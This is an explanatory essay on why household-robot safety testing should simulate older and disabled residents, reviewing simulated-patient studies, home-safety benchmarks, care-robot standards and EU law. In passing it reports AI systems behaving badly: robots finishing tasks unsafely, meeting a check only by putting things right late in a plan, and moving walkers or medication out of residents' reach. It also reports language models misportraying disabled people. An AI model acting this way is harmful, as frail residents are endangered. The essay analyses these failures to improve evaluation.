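Suppose a resident with hearing loss needs speech of at least 55 decibels to follow it, and so can understand the robot only within about 1.8 metres. If the robot approaches at 0.6 metres per second, it covers that distance in three seconds, so a two-second warning leaves her one second to move. With the television on, she may not hear the warning. Raising the robot's volume may not help, because many people with hearing loss hear loud speech without making out the words.

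A simulator that treats every spoken warning as heard would credit the robot even when a resident hadn't heard or understood the warning. A safer robot would wait for a sign that the resident has understood, such as a nod or a step aside. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* notes that datasets contain few older voices or unusual speech patterns, so the robot may also misunderstand a resident who tells it to stop.

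A resident with low vision may rely on furniture staying where she remembers it. Suppose the robot moves a chair into her path while cleaning, and she can't see the chair until she is half a metre away. If she walks at 0.8 metres per second and takes a second to stop, she hits it. Someone walking at the same speed who noticed the chair from two metres away would stop with 1.2 metres to spare. The chair's old spot is also dangerous, because she may reach for the chair back or try to sit down there.

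The distance at which a resident with low vision notices a chair depends on the light and on how well the chair stands out from the floor. Simulators that produce camera images for the robot already have the colours and lighting needed to estimate this distance roughly.

### One task, three residents

Suppose a resident asks the robot to put away her medication and clear the hall. Two boxes of tablets are on the hall table, her shoes are on the floor and a dining chair is by the front door. If the score depended on where these objects end up, the robot would be judged by the same standard for every resident, but the safe way to do the task depends on her disabilities.

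A resident with moderate dementia could take a double dose if her tablets are left out, or miss one if they are moved to an unfamiliar cupboard. She and the person who manages her medication should decide in advance where to keep them, perhaps in a locked dispenser. When she asks for her evening tablet again, the robot should answer patiently and check the record, but not give her another dose. If she has forgotten that she agreed to let it move her shoes, it should show her where they are and give them back if she wants them, despite her earlier consent. The robot should also keep the route to the toilet clear and lit overnight.

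A resident with hearing loss and a good memory can manage her own medication, but she has to know where it is. After moving it, the robot should come into view, wait for her to look and show her the new location on a screen. The robot should not pass close behind her while clearing the hall, because she may not hear its motors.

A resident with low vision may tell the two boxes apart by where they stand. If the robot swaps them, she could take the wrong drug. It should put each box in its usual place, say where each one is and wait for her to reply. It should also return the shoes and the chair to exactly where she expects them. It shouldn't then park silently in the hall, where it would become an obstacle.

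A spoken message may fail if a resident has hearing loss, a written one may fail if she has low vision, and either may fail if she has dementia. A robot that doesn't know her needs could use both speech and a screen, then wait for a response. To test whether this worked, the simulator would have to run until her next dose of medication is due. It could then check whether she finds the right pill, takes it only once and reaches the front door without hitting anything.

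### Simulated data about older people at home

Tanaka and colleagues simulated an older person living alone to produce data for developing software that detects unusual behaviour. The simulator first schedules meals and sleep, then adds necessary activities such as using the toilet, and fills the remaining time with other activities such as reading. The simulated person sets off virtual motion, pressure, power and water sensors while walking around a studio flat. The simulator can generate ten years of data in 100 minutes.

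Most of her unusual behaviour depends on her score, out of 30, in the MMSE dementia screening test. With M as the score, the average number of episodes a month is:

- wandering: 56 − 1.86M
- leaving an appliance or tap on: 30 − M
- each of two kinds of fall: 2 − M/15

Over nine simulated years, the score declines from 29 to about 19.5, with random monthly variation. This decline raises wandering from about two episodes a month to 20, and forgotten appliances and taps from one to about ten. Linking these behaviours to one score is useful because a household robot would often face several of them together.

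Some of the details are unrealistic. By the end, the formulas give about 17 falls a year, although only about one in four older people falls in a year. She gets up and walks on 30 seconds after each fall. The simulator schedules sleep before it adds wandering in the remaining time, so she apparently never gets out of bed to wander at night. Tanaka and colleagues report that their daily schedules vary more realistically than those of earlier simulators, but one of the two real datasets they used for comparison came from a 26-year-old.

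Ugai, Htun and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Multimodal Dataset for Empowering Safety and Well-being in Home Environments*, used VirtualHome to create examples for software that detects dangers to older people. They made 1,218 short videos from 203 scripts and recorded the position and state of the objects at each step. They also added 37 actions, including four kinds of fall, to VirtualHome's original 21.

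The 16 actions listed for the scripts do not include falling. The scripts contain 106 instances of switching an appliance on and 106 of switching one off, which suggests that nobody leaves one on. The simulator imitates older people by making the person in some videos move slowly.

Ugai and colleagues ran a competition to find risky situations, explain them and suggest safer ways to reach the same goal. It accepted six entries, and one risk identified was reaching for something overhead. Suggesting an alternative is a useful test for a household robot, which could fetch the object itself. But the risks all come from what the person does, because the home has no robot that could create new ones.

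### Language-model patients

Gangaraju and colleagues built a text simulator in which the language model GPT-5 mini plays a person with Alzheimer's disease. The user chooses a stage of the disease, a care setting and an activity, such as taking medicine. The model receives these choices, the current and next steps of the activity, and the most recent part of the conversation. It replies with a few words of speech and sometimes an action, such as looking away.

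Fourteen people, most with training in dementia care, took part in 18 sessions and rated 112 replies for realism. The average rating was roughly 3.5 to 4 out of 5. For taking medicine, the average fell from 4.2 in the early stage to 3.8 in the middle stage and 3.6 in the late stage, but each figure comes from only one or two sessions.

Participants commented on 20 replies, mostly to point out faults. Nine comments were about the activity, such as a person with moderate dementia planning several steps ahead. In five, participants found the simulated person too compliant. In four, they thought she didn't fit the setting, for example because she kept her own tablets in an assisted-living home that would store them centrally. A robot that practised putting tablets away with her could learn the wrong place to store them in that home.

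The model's memory loss also differs from that of people with Alzheimer's. The model loses anything outside the recent conversation, a limit its builders set to keep its replies consistent and its instructions short. Early Alzheimer's mainly affects memory of recent events, while older memories last longer.

*DemMA* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) models memory in more detail. Each simulated patient has a life history, a personality and one of nine dementia profiles, which specify the kinds of memory the patient can still use. Song and colleagues used several language models together to write 2,709 conversations, with labels for movements, facial expressions and sounds. They then trained one smaller model on these conversations to play all nine kinds of patient.

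Five clinical experts gave the simulated patients an average of 3.7 out of 5 for realism, while language-model judges gave them between 4.15 and 4.29. The experts gave their lowest score to how well the actions fitted the patient and the conversation. This is a serious weakness for household robotics because a robot has to respond to what residents do as well as what they say.

Experts and medical students could usually identify a simulated patient's type of dementia from a conversation. Song and colleagues present this as evidence that the patients are useful for teaching, but exaggerated symptoms would also make the types easier to tell apart. The researchers warn that their patients may oversimplify dementia or reinforce stereotypes.

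Neither project simulates the patient's body or home, and published examples of such a patient in a household simulator are hard to find. A developer could connect DemMA's "standing up" label to a motion clip, but the robot would still need information about where the patient was going and why.

### Robots that learn from simulated patients

In *A Simulated Experiment to Explore Robotic Dialogue Strategies for People with Dementia*, Yuan, Sadovnik and colleagues (2021) trained a robot to respond to repeated questions. The robot always answers, then may ask a follow-up question to draw the person into conversation. It learned how often to ask follow-up questions, and how difficult to make them, from four simulated people ranging from no impairment to severe dementia.

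If q is the question's difficulty from 1 to 3, the robot earns q points for a relevant reply and half a point for an irrelevant one, and loses 0.2q if the person doesn't reply. The simulated person with moderate dementia and medium engagement gives a relevant reply to a medium-difficulty question 50% of the time, an irrelevant reply 25% of the time and no reply 25% of the time. The average reward is

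0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 0.5 − 0.25 × 0.4 = 1.025

The robot earns an average of 0.67 points for asking an easy question and 0.70 for a difficult one, so it learned to ask medium-difficulty questions. When the person has severe dementia, the robot loses points on average even for easy questions, so it learned to ask follow-up questions as rarely as the simulator allowed.

The robot learned the right answer for these numbers, but the researchers chose the numbers. The reward also assumes that someone who doesn't reply gains nothing from the conversation. Each episode ends after one exchange, so the simulation can't show whether the follow-up stopped her from asking the same question again.

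In *Integrating Reinforcement Learning and AI Agents for Adaptive Robotic Interaction and Assistance*, Yuan, Hasnaeen and colleagues (2025) simulated a person who needs help with tasks such as shopping. At any moment, she may be forgetful, confused, angry or disengaged, and each state can make the others more likely. For example, her chance of becoming angry at the next step rises from its usual 5% to 13% if she is confused. A language model turns her current states into words and actions. The robot can do nothing, encourage her, give a hint or tell her what to do.

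In Yuan and colleagues' simulation, a person with dementia who is forgetful stays forgetful 40% of the time after a hint from the robot and 5% of the time after an instruction. Without help, she almost always stays forgetful. Neither a hint nor an instruction directly changes her anger, even if the robot has already told her the same thing ten times. Yuan and colleagues say that their probabilities simplify dementia and don't represent differences between people.

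*Learning-Based Strategy Design for Robot-Assisted Reminiscence Therapy Based on a Developed Model* (2021) uses a similar approach for a robot that encourages people to talk about old memories. Its simulated person varies in emotion, confusion and the relevance of her replies. These projects show how to train a robot on changing mental states, but they focus on conversation and guidance and don't test whether a resident can still find her tablets after the robot has tidied the hall.

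### The case against simulated identities

Language models may misrepresent the people they imitate. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared answers from 3,200 people with those from four language models asked to speak as members of 16 groups, including people with impaired vision.

Researchers expected models to misportray some groups because much of the writing that mentions a group comes from outsiders. To test this, they collected answers from members of each group and from outsiders imitating them, then measured which the models' answers resembled more. For questions about what life is like with impaired vision, the models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' in 18 of 24 comparisons. In an answer about immigration, one model said it could not "visually observe the nuances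 of the US-Mexican border", as if blindness would dominate every opinion.

The researchers link misportrayal of disabled people to a history of outsiders speaking for them. Some studies simulated disability instead of involving disabled people, for example by blindfolding sighted volunteers. Assistive VR Gym's headset could similarly blur a volunteer's view, but the volunteer would still lack a blind person's years of practice.

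Wang and colleagues also found that the models gave less varied answers than real group members did. They attribute this to training that rewards the most likely next words. When they increased the randomness of GPT-4's output, it produced nonsense before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

Their third objection is that asking a model to speak as a member of a group treats identity as a fixed set of traits. This can make differences between groups seem inborn and larger than they are.

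The evidence is of limited use for household robotics because the experiments used models from 2023 and asked for opinions rather than testing behaviour in a home. They also did not include dementia or hearing loss, and they grouped blindness, low vision and colour blindness together. But the explanation for misportrayal may apply even more strongly to advanced dementia, since people who have it can rarely write about their own experience.

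*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language-model users with 451 people in tests of AI assistants. The simulated users gave more positive feedback than the people did, and more capable models were not reliably more realistic. The positive feedback is consistent with the complaint that Gangaraju and colleagues' patients were too compliant. A robot trained with overly compliant residents would get too little practice at accepting a refusal.

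### Finding faults before real people take part

Wang and colleagues accept that researchers may want to supplement real participants with simulated people, for instance in a pilot study or when taking part could distress someone.

In *Peeking Ahead of the Field Study*, Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) had 20 people cross a road in front of a self-driving car, and showed videos of the car to 20 AI personas modelled on those people. Average crossing times were close, at 5.25 seconds for the people and 5.07 for the personas, but the personas varied less and were overconfident. Five researchers interviewed afterwards thought personas could help prepare a study or add simulated responses from older and disabled people.

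Using simulated residents to prepare a study is safer than adding their responses to its results, because older and disabled people differ in ways that the simulation may miss. If a simulated resident asks for her pill twice and the robot gives her two doses, the developers have found a dangerous fault, even if her wording is unrealistic. They can fix it before anyone with dementia uses the robot.

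Simulated failures can be misleading too. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), AI assistants failed every task in the hardest group with simulated users but succeeded 31% of the time with real people in the United States. In a moderately difficult group, they succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users and 39% with real people. Developers should therefore check whether a real resident could plausibly behave in the way that caused a failure, and shouldn't treat a good score as evidence of safety. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* likewise treats simulation results as necessary evidence before laboratory trials, but not as proof that a robot will be reliable in a real home.

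## What safety benchmarks and standards ask for

Developers have little outside reason to simulate older and disabled residents. Recent home-safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, specify objects and hazards in detail but rarely who lives in the home. Safety standards and European law require makers to consider vulnerable people, but don't require simulated tests that include them before a robot can be sold.

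### Why the final state is not enough

Most household benchmarks score a robot by checking the home at the end of the task against a list of conditions, such as "the apple is on the plate". Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *IS-Bench*, point out that this method can miss a hazard. A robot that puts the apple on a dirty plate and then wipes the plate leaves the home in the same final state as one that wipes the plate first.

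IS-Bench ties each safety condition to a risky action. The simulator checks some conditions before the action (the plate must be clean before the apple goes on it) and others afterwards (the robot must turn off the stove after cooking). It checks about a quarter of the 388 risks beforehand. A robot passes only if it finishes the task and meets every condition its actions trigger.

A developer could write a condition for the hallway in the same form, requiring any walker the robot moves to end up within its owner's reach. But the simulated home would need to include an owner, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that theirs changes only through the robot's actions, not those of human users. Timing would also be a problem, because a robot meets an "afterwards" condition if it puts things right later in its plan. It could bring the walker back ten steps later and still pass, even if the owner had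 already tried to get up.

Checking the process changes the results greatly. GPT-4o finished 81.3% of the tasks but only 33.8% safely, so it broke at least one safety condition in more than half of the tasks it finished. When Lu and colleagues told it to list the risks before planning, it met more of the safety conditions, but it finished only 53.8% of the tasks and its rate of safe success didn't change. A developer judged on finished tasks alone would remove that instruction. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to what current AI can do, but the incentive to remove the instruction comes from the scoring rule rather than the model.

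### Counting the residents

Four other recent projects test different parts of home safety. *SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues, 2026) puts hazards into simulated kitchens and tests whether a model deals with them while doing a chore. *HomeSafeBench* (Yao, Wen and colleagues, 2025) sends a simulated robot around a home to look for hazards. The similarly named *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses videos of robots doing something dangerous. *HomeGuard* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to judge from a photograph of a room whether an instruction would be dangerous there.

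| Benchmark or dataset | Size | Main result | Older or disabled residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| IS-Bench, from Lu and colleagues | 161 scenarios, 388 risks | GPT-4o finished 81.3% of tasks, 33.8% safely | None; no human activity in the simulation |
| SafetyALFRED, from Torres-Fonseca and colleagues | 30 kitchens, six kinds of hazard | The best model recognised 92.5% of hazards and dealt with 60.1% | None described |
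| HomeSafeBench, from Yao and colleagues | 1,000 tasks, 3,000 hazards | The best existing model scored 34.7%, a human inspector 98.0% | None described; one kind of hazard concerns children |
| HomeSafe-Bench, from Pu and colleagues | 438 videos | The best model scored 28.4 out of 100 | None labelled |
| HomeGuard, from Lu and colleagues | 10,257 unsafe and 5,710 safe scenarios | Training improved risk prediction by 30.6% and 41.7% for two sizes of model | Unknown; the model receives only a photograph and an instruction |

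A reasonable estimate for the first four is zero or close to it. Some HomeSafe-Bench videos may show an older person, but the labels don't include age, frailty or mobility aids, so that person's needs cannot affect the score.

### A walker as a trip hazard

Leaving residents out can also make a safety test reward the wrong behaviour. Yao and colleagues define a trip hazard as an object on the floor that could make someone stumble "during normal movement". Their example is a banana in a hallway. They don't mention walkers, but a parked walker fits the definition, so a robot that cleared away every trip hazard would put the walker in a cupboard, and this would count as a safety improvement.

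Annotators marked 136 places in the homes where an object could be dangerous, and gave each place exactly one kind of hazard. One label is enough for paper beside a stove, which could catch fire whoever lives there. But a walker in a hallway might trip a visitor and also keeps its owner upright, so a hazard label alone doesn't describe it adequately.

SafetyALFRED has a similar problem because it requires the model to take one prescribed corrective action whenever it meets a hazard, before continuing with its chore. This makes sense if the stove has been left on, but the right thing to do with a walker depends on where its owner is sitting.

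The models in SafetyALFRED also did badly with fall hazards, and Torres-Fonseca and colleagues call falls the most frequent source of injury. Even with a written description of the scene, the best model dealt with only 16.9% of fall and trip hazards, while the best model for fire hazards dealt with every one. Nearly all the models reported a hazard in more than half of the scenes where the researchers hadn't added one. A robot with the same tendency might keep tidying away things that a resident with low vision had deliberately left in a particular place.

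HomeSafeBench shows how a benchmark could account for different residents without simulating them. It counts a kitchen knife on a television stand as a hazard because a child could reach it, which requires only a rule about reach. For a resident who uses a walker, a similar rule would count it as a hazard if her telephone or walker was too far away.

### How bad, and how soon

Pu and colleagues grade how serious an accident would be, which many benchmarks don't. Level 1 injuries need no medical care, level 2 injuries need treatment, level 3 injuries need a hospital stay or emergency care, and level 4 injuries are life-threatening. The same collision can cause injuries of different levels, depending on whom the robot hits. A bump to the hip may bruise a healthy 30-year-old, but it could make a woman with osteoporosis fall and break her hip.

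The builders drew partly on injury reports from about 100 American hospitals. Those reports record each patient's age, so for a future version the builders could check how often similar accidents put older people in hospital.

The deadline for stopping a robot also depends on the person in its path. For each video, annotators marked the moment after which harm becomes very likely, and set the deadline 200 milliseconds earlier. A robot moving at 0.6 metres per second travels 12 centimetres in that time. If the person can step aside, harm may still be avoidable when the robot is very close, but if not, the deadline has to be earlier. That would be hard to meet for the monitoring system that Pu and colleagues built, which took an average of 3.1 seconds to respond. At the same speed, a robot would travel almost 1.9 metres in that time.

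### The same instruction in two homes

HomeGuard comes closest to the kind of test needed for the hallway case. Its training data includes pairs of edited photographs with the same instruction but one changed detail that makes it dangerous. For example, "heat food in the microwave" is safe with a ceramic bowl but not with a metal one. A pair for the hallway could use the instruction "clear the floor" in two homes that are identical except that a resident needs the walker in one and a visitor has left it behind in the other.

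A photograph of the hallway might not show the difference, so the model would also need a short description of who lives there. Lu and colleagues based their 33 safety principles partly on guidance from OSHA and HSE, the American and British workplace safety regulators. That guidance is good on hot surfaces and damaged wiring, but people who are over 80 or have dementia are less common in workplaces than in homes.

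Other benchmarks focus on the object or the instruction. *CAPSafe* (2026) lists 41 causes of harm and stores the conditions for each as properties of objects, such as their material, temperature or cleanliness. A developer could add "needed by" to those properties. SafeAgentBench has 450 hazardous tasks, and models refused only 5% to 10% of hazardous instructions, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026). But refusing hazardous instructions wouldn't protect the woman in the chair, because an instruction to tidy a hallway isn't hazardous.

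### A known risk without a test

In *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) survey the safety of robots controlled by models that combine vision, language and action. They warn that dropping something, gripping too hard or bumping into a person is more serious when that person is a child, is elderly or has limited mobility. They add that vulnerable people can't always be expected to step in when a robot follows an unsafe plan. They also give the example of a robot that avoids a collision but blocks a wheelchair user's path.

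Their table lists 17 safety benchmarks and describes none of them as testing for these problems. Fifteen of the 17 run only in simulation, so a shortage of simulated tests doesn't explain the gap.

The problem is easy to miss partly because of how the survey's formulas measure safety. One common measure is the share of episodes in which the robot takes at least one action from a fixed list of unsafe actions. Putting a walker in a cupboard would have to be on that list for some residents but not others. The usual collision rate counts a light touch and a hard blow equally.

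Li and colleagues also describe CostNav, a navigation benchmark that subtracts the cost of failures from the value of the finished job:

net value = R − (w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + …)

R is the robot's reward for the task, each C is a type of penalty, such as for collision damage or lost time, and each w is the weight given to that penalty. A penalty for leaving a resident stranded would fit easily into this formula and serve the same purpose as c in the hallway sum, but someone has to add it and decide how large it should be.

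### The standard for care robots

ISO 13482, published in 2014, is the main international safety standard for personal care robots. It covers mobile servant robots, which do jobs around the home, as well as robots that physically assist or carry people. Designers following the standard should consider differences in the knowledge and physical condition of both users and bystanders when they look for hazards. They should therefore consider a resident who uses a wheelchair, even if she never gives the robot an instruction.

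The standard lets a maker consider frail residents without including one in a simulator or recruiting one for a trial. A maker can use simulation to support its risk assessment, but a good simulated score doesn't replace evidence that the actual machine is safe.

*Who Owns The Robot?* (2025), a study of robots meant to support wellbeing, identifies two further limits of ISO 13482. The standard doesn't appear to cover psychological and emotional safety, which matters if a resident with dementia is frightened by a robot she doesn't recognise. It also excludes robots that are medical devices. The study cites earlier work that found a regulatory gap for robots in private homes. Its participants wanted makers to test robots on a diverse range of people.

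ISO has been revising the standard under a broader title, "safety requirements for service robots". The new title could make it clearer that the standard applies to a general household humanoid, but a wider scope wouldn't by itself require tests with frail people.

The exclusion of medical devices may also affect how makers describe their products. Medical devices face stricter rules, including clearance by the Food and Drug Administration in the United States and CE marking under separate medical rules in Europe. A company may have to meet these rules if it sells a robot to compensate for a disability, but may not have to if it sells the same robot to save time on laundry. This may give makers a reason to keep disabled people out of their advertising, though there is no direct evidence that any company has done so for this reason.

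### Contact limits from the factory

The best-known limits on how hard a robot may press or hit someone come from industry. ISO published them in 2016 in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work beside people, and in 2025 brought that material into ISO 10218-2, its standard for industrial robot applications.

The pressure limits come mainly from a University of Mainz study, in which researchers pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults to find the pressure at which it began to hurt. The limits on total force come mainly from a review of earlier research and are meant to prevent anything worse than a minor injury such as a bruise. When a robot presses steadily on someone, as when it traps them against a wall, the force limits include 140 newtons on the chest, 160 on the forearm and 180 on the pelvis. The limits for a brief blow to these areas are twice as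 high.

These numbers fit many older residents poorly. Thin skin can tear under a force that would only bruise a healthy worker, and weak bones can break more easily. Pain is also a less reliable warning for someone with nerve damage, who may be injured before she feels anything. In RCareWorld's trial on a real arm, the user was comfortable with forces of up to 20 newtons, an eighth of the industrial limit for the forearm. The trial figure describes comfort, not injury, but a robot could stay well within the industrial limit and still be very unpleasant to live with.

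Force limits are also a poor guide to whether a person will keep her balance. Suppose a 30-kilogram robot runs into a 60-kilogram resident near her hips and sets her moving at 0.2 metres per second, as in the earlier example. Her momentum changes by 60 × 0.2 = 12 newton-seconds. If the contact lasts a tenth of a second, the average force is 120 newtons, and the peak might be about 190. The robot would be within the industrial limit for a brief blow to the pelvis, which is 360 newtons, but if she was already leaning forward, she would have to take a step or fall.

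A simulator could combine the two checks by recording both the contact force and the change in the resident's margin of stability. It would still need better injury data for older people, because simulating a contact precisely is of limited use if nobody knows what force is safe.

### What European law adds

The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. Makers must assess the risks of a machine's intended use and of misuse they could reasonably foresee. If a machine relies on self-evolving machine learning for a safety function, an outside body has to assess it. This requirement could apply to a household robot that learns when to stop for people, depending on how its safety system works.

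The regulation also requires designers to allow for differences in operators' size, strength and stamina. An operator is someone who uses, cleans or maintains the machine, so this requirement may not cover the woman in the chair. The rules still protect her as a person exposed to the machine's dangers.

The General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, lists older people and people with disabilities among the vulnerable consumers whose risks must be considered when judging whether a product is safe. For a product that already has its own safety law, the regulation covers only the risks that law leaves out. It's unclear whether a robot putting a walker out of reach would be one of those risks.

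Neither regulation requires simulated tests with vulnerable users. A maker could meet its duties through design, warnings, physical tests or a combination of these. If a simulator helped a maker show that it had considered frail residents, the maker would have a reason under European law to build one, but a weaker reason than if the law required simulated tests.

### What makers report

Robot makers have published few results from older or disabled people. The pilots by Hello Robot and Labrador are exceptions, and they show that companies can work with disabled people before a product is widely available.

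There is less evidence from the makers of general-purpose humanoids. 1X's launch text and product page for NEO describe no tests with older or disabled users, and Figure's success rate in unfamiliar homes doesn't show whether a resident could still reach what she needed afterwards. The companies may run tests they don't publish, but buyers can't use those to judge a robot.

### Home trials or simulation?

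One view is that makers should put their effort into supervised trials in real homes, since simulated people are too simple to trust. The results from Assistive Gym support this. Two robots had the same average success rate with simulated people, but with real people one succeeded 50% of the time and the other 16%. Real homes also contain problems that a developer wouldn't think to simulate, such as a handbag hanging on a resident's walker.

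The opposing view is that some situations are too dangerous or too rare for a trial. A responsible researcher would not let a robot knock over an 85-year-old to see whether she could recover, or give her a double dose of medicine. Rare accidents also take a long time to measure. If a trial lasts n days without a serious injury, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n a day, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that serious injuries happen less than once in 10,000 days would take 30,000 days without one, for example in 100 homes over ten months.

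The robot's software might change several times in those ten months. Li and colleagues warn that an update can make previously safe behaviour unsafe without anyone noticing until something goes wrong. A company can rerun thousands of simulated evenings overnight after each update, but it can't repeat a ten-month home trial every time.

Engineers can rehearse some dangerous cases outside simulation, for example by driving a robot into a crash-test dummy or testing its response to a fall with a trained volunteer on a mat. Many important failures are also safe to observe under supervision. An occupational therapist could sit with a resident while the robot tidies her hallway, see where it leaves her walker, and return the walker before she needs it.

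A few supervised trials would probably reveal more about the hallway mistake at first than a detailed simulator, because they would show what residents keep nearby and why. Simulation would then be the better way to test for the same mistake in hundreds of floor plans and after every update. Tests of collisions and falls have to start with simulation and dummies, followed by home trials to check whether the simulated residents move and react realistically. Li and colleagues also recommend combining large-scale simulation with selected physical tests.

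Benchmark designers could encourage both kinds of testing without waiting for a new standard. They could add homes where a resident uses a walker or wheelchair and publish the results for those homes separately. If 5% of the homes had such a resident, a robot that failed in every one of them could still score 95% overall.
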